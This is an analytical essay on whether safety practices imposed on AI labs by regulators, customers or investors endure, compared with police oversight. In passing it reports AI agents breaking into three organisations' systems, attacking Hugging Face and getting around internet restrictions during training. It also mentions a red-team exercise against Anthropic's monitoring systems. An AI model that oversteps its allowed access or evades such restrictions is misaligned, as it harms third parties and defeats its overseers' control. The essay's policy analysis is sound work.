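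The case shows that a lab can keep a practice its leaders chose even when a powerful customer objects. It isn't evidence that mandated practices last, because no outside body had required Anthropic to adopt these limits. A lab that had adopted the same limits only to satisfy a regulator might have welcomed the chance to drop them.

Hours after Anthropic's deadline passed, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide models for the department's classified systems. OpenAI accepted lawful use as the general standard but said its contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. Critics called the wording too loose, and within days OpenAI added more explicit terms on surveillance. A lab's refusal can therefore shift the work to a competitor without preventing the use the lab objected to, unless the competitor insists on equally strict terms.

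### Investors' conditions

Investors can pressure a lab in the same way. In 2025 SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI but said the total could fall to $20 billion if the company did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI therefore risked losing up to $20 billion if it missed the deadline, while the attorneys general of California and Delaware were still deciding whether to object. They still got OpenAI to leave the nonprofit in control. SoftBank's condition gave the company a strong reason to settle any dispute that might delay the restructuring, though it concerned corporate structure and did not directly require weaker safety practices.

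Investors may also care about safety because they bear some of the cost of accidents. Zheng reports that Anthropic warned them in a confidential prospectus that its AI agents could delete data or carry out financial transactions by mistake. It said that courts might not enforce the contract terms that limit its liability for such errors, and that even enforceable limits might be too high to protect it. This potential liability gives Anthropic a financial reason to prevent accidents, but the warning doesn't show that investors asked for any particular safeguard.

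## How does an AI lab differ from a public agency under outside pressure?

An AI lab is probably less likely than a public agency to keep a mandated practice that delays its products. It has competitors, its technology changes quickly, and it holds most of the evidence about its own conduct. But its safety staff are often keener on outside scrutiny than police officers were.

No mandate on a lab has ended, so the nearest comparison is with what labs have done voluntarily. In 2026 Anthropic withdrew a pledge to pause development if its safeguards weren't ready. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work without being ordered to.

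### Competition and Anthropic's pledge

A lab that delays a model may lose customers to one that doesn't, whereas a police department has no rival that gains when it slows down to review a shooting. In the earlier worked example, a competitive loss of this kind ended a practice that staff had learned to run efficiently.

Anthropic used a similar argument when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework. The original policy of September 2023 set capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

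| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing if safeguards aren't ready | A commitment, with an exception | No commitment |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Kept, whatever competitors do |
| Security against theft of models by foreign governments | Required at a future level of capability | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Reports on overall risk | No regular series | Published every three to six months |
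| Plans for later safeguards | Broad and mostly undefined | A detailed public list of goals, none binding |

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. It often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. Williams and Freund also report its argument that less responsible developers would take the lead if it slowed down and others didn't. In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

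Anthropic's pledge was always weaker than it looked. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second let it do so if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Some critics complained that Anthropic had let people think the pledge was binding. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments".

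Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other labs will use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. But they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and keeping the pledge while relying on the exception would have given the company a reason to play down the extra risk from each new model. They concluded that an honest, weaker policy was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep.

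Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already built without too great a burden, and withdrew a promise to accept a burden it had not yet faced. Nobody will find out whether it would have kept that promise. A legal duty would have been harder to drop, because a company can't repeal a statute the way it can revise its own policy. If the law had also bound its competitors, Anthropic would have had less reason to want to drop the duty.

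Competition makes expensive practices less likely to last, especially when a mandate covers only one lab. Delaying a model, for example, can be very expensive. Former federal contractors also had competitors, but their gains in Black employment continued after they stopped being contractors, probably because better recruitment cost them little.

### Pauses that nobody ordered

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August, it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success.

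After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026), held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September it announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked the September pause to an agent that had got around internet restrictions during training, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents involving government websites.

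These pauses show that labs will sometimes accept a delay even in a race. They also make it harder to credit mandates with any change in the same period. A researcher who compared OpenAI's conduct before and after August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to fine labs, would find a sudden increase in caution, but the attack on Hugging Face is a much more obvious cause. Cincinnati's police reforms are similarly hard to attribute because they followed both riots and a federal agreement.

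Fear of regulators may still have contributed, since both companies had reason to expect investigations and new laws. A lab that had no incident but changed its conduct when a law took effect would be better evidence of a mandate's effect.

The companies also decided for themselves when to restart, whereas a police department can't release itself from a decree. OpenAI, for example, said it would resume the work it paused in September once it was confident it had added enough safeguards.

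### Tests that go out of date

A public agency's rule that supervisors must investigate every use of force will still make sense in ten years, but a test for dangerous AI may not. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests can no longer show that the risk is low, though they don't show that it is high either. The company supported a longer laboratory trial, but found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

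Studies of AI labs may be going out of date faster than before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the pace has doubled, models will advance as much during a one-year study as they once did in two years.

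A law that required one particular test could keep labs running it after it had stopped being useful. A lab would then pass its inspections but learn nothing about the danger. But a lab that is free to update its procedures can also weaken them. Anthropic has revised its policy at least five times since 2023, most recently in May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the lower of two thresholds for AI that can do AI research. Anthropic had promised that when a model reached that threshold, it would make a written case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The company considered its old system too rigid, which is a reasonable objection in a fast-moving field, but the revision also freed it from that obligation.

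Because AI labs move quickly, any specific test is less likely to stay useful. A mandate would probably last longer if it specified who must examine a model and what they can see, and let the examiners choose the tests. But frequent releases give staff more chance to make a procedure routine, because they repeat it several times a year.

### Who holds the evidence?

People outside a police department produce much of the evidence about its conduct. Residents complain, hospitals treat injuries and cities pay damages. By contrast, an AI lab may have the only record of a skipped test or of a model misbehaving in an internal experiment. This makes safety practices less likely to last at a lab, because they are easier to abandon when nobody outside can notice.

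A lab may also have a reason not to examine its models too closely. Under Anthropic's old policy, finding that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund report that the company gave this perverse incentive as a reason for rewriting the policy.

METR's study of Anthropic shows how access to internal information can help outside reviewers. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR's researchers saw internal data on training and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders could hardly have made that judgement from published information.

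However, readers had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, increasing the risks that worried METR.

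An AI lab that publishes details of its safety practices may help someone else build something dangerous. Police monitors rarely face this problem, because publishing how a department reviews its officers doesn't carry that risk. Secrecy also serves the lab's commercial interest, so outsiders can't tell how much its redactions were influenced by safety and how much by business.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

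In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access". By late November both labs had made agreements with outside groups, though on quite different terms. The table compares the most extensive arrangement at Anthropic with one of OpenAI's four, using details from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

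| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six, with office space and company hardware | Six, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrowly defined redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
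| Protest | METR can publicly question redactions | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

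OpenAI's other three assessors also have narrow assignments. METR's first assessment covers a single training run. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI employees' messages on Slack, the company's internal chat system (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the approved list.

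Mowshowitz welcomed the assessments but noted that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, whereas checking compliance is a police monitor's main job. The programme could therefore produce useful research on OpenAI's models without revealing whether the company had dropped a required practice.

OpenAI and Anthropic both choose who examines them, which makes independence a problem. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes this criticism of OpenAI, though the magazine's parent organisation is suing the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. But Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture for evaluations, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going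 rogue* reports on an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab.

Some outside review began well before the September promises, so the White House Accord didn't create the practice. METR's publication list includes a review of an Anthropic risk report from October 2025 and a three-week exercise, published in March 2026, in which a METR employee attacked Anthropic's monitoring systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* does report OpenAI as saying that its new assessments support its commitments under the Accord.

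Both labs can still let these arrangements lapse. A regulator could make them more durable by choosing the evaluators and guaranteeing their access, much as the FTC gained the power to approve or remove Facebook's assessor in 2019.

### Staff who want more scrutiny

Many Pittsburgh police officers resented the reforms imposed on them, whereas some of the strongest demands for caution at AI labs come from employees. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that Amodei called for a slower pace after researchers left Anthropic and voiced concerns about existential threats from AI. Staff with such views could help a mandated practice last by defending it after outside pressure eased, as personnel specialists defended equal employment offices in the 1980s.

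Those specialists' departments were secure, but an AI lab can dismiss the people who defend a practice. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers closely involved with the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and committed a "significant breach of trust", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). The researchers said their work with outside groups was part of their jobs.

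Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI fired, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak to outsiders. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to working with external assessors. Even if the company was right to fire the researchers, other employees may now be more cautious about what they tell an evaluator.

Researchers who disagree with a lab can leave, and they usually have good job prospects elsewhere. A resignation can draw public attention to a problem, but it removes someone who might have kept a safety practice going. Those who stay may own shares that would gain value from a successful launch.

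Safety staff also need resources. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but gave it only 1% to 2%. Even a sympathetic team can't run many demanding tests with so little computing power.

### New and contested duties

A judge who orders a police department to stop using excessive force is enforcing constitutional rights that courts have interpreted for decades. The law on AI labs is much less settled. California's suit against OpenAI relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. To grant what the state wants, a judge would have to decide that the company's testing broke those laws and then work out what safe testing requires.

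A lab that adopts a practice to meet a contested legal duty may drop the practice if a higher court rejects the duty. Federal politics adds to the uncertainty. Arbel describes how the technology industry has organised to resist even modest rules, and President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing".

This difference probably makes mandated practices less likely to last, but unclear law can encourage companies to do more, as it did when American employers set up equal employment offices in the 1970s. Those employers faced thousands of lawsuits a year, far more than AI labs face, although a large judgment against one lab could quickly make the others more careful.

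### Labs that help write the rules

AI labs have much more influence over the rules they face than city officials do. City officials can negotiate the terms of a police decree, but they don't write the constitutional standard behind it. In AI, eleven other companies adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and these voluntary documents became a foundation for the laws in California and New York and for Europe's code of practice.

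Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that labs use safety evaluations partly to steer governments towards voluntary standards. In 2024, for example, Amodei said in response to a proposed California law that the science of testing AI was too young for very prescriptive legislation. Yew and Judge don't claim that the evaluations are useless, and Amodei had a fair point about the science. He has since become more insistent about the danger, and in a June 2026 essay on the need for government action he described AI models as "tools of global and national strategic consequence".

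Lab employees know more about these systems than most legislators do, so a rule based on their existing work is likely to be workable. It is also likely to last, because the company already has the staff and methods to follow it. But it may require little that the company wasn't already doing. Anthropic now meets its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so it could drop the pause pledge from its main policy without necessarily affecting its legal compliance.

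Labs also help decide what counts as independent evaluation. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more open in negotiations. If judges come to accept an evaluator's presence as proof of careful testing, a lab could benefit from an evaluator who sees very little. Edelman found American judges making a similar mistake with employers' grievance procedures.

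### Which older findings still apply?

Because of these differences, some findings from studies of police departments and hospitals, though not all, don't apply to AI labs. Court-ordered gains in the number of Black police officers lasted partly because officers stay in their jobs for years, and nothing comparable keeps a safety test in use. The size of an effect in one field is also a poor guide to its size in another.

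But much of the older evidence comes from private companies with competitors, including the federal contractors and the Californian workplaces that had fewer injuries after random inspections. Other findings depend on features that labs share with public agencies. Ontario's hospitals reported their own use of surgical checklists as near-perfect, and a lab that reports on its own testing has the same opportunity to exaggerate.

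Labs also resemble agencies in that some practices take less effort to maintain than others. Software that isolates agents during a test could outlast a committee's willingness to delay a launch, much as NASA's redesigned booster joints outlasted the agency's caution. Engineers would still have to update the software as models became more capable.

Evidence that outside mandates failed in public agencies probably applies to AI labs more reliably than evidence that they succeeded. Washington's police weakened their reporting rules after oversight ended, even though no rival department stood to gain from the extra work the rules required. A lab under commercial pressure would have a stronger reason to weaken a burdensome practice, and outsiders would be less likely to notice.
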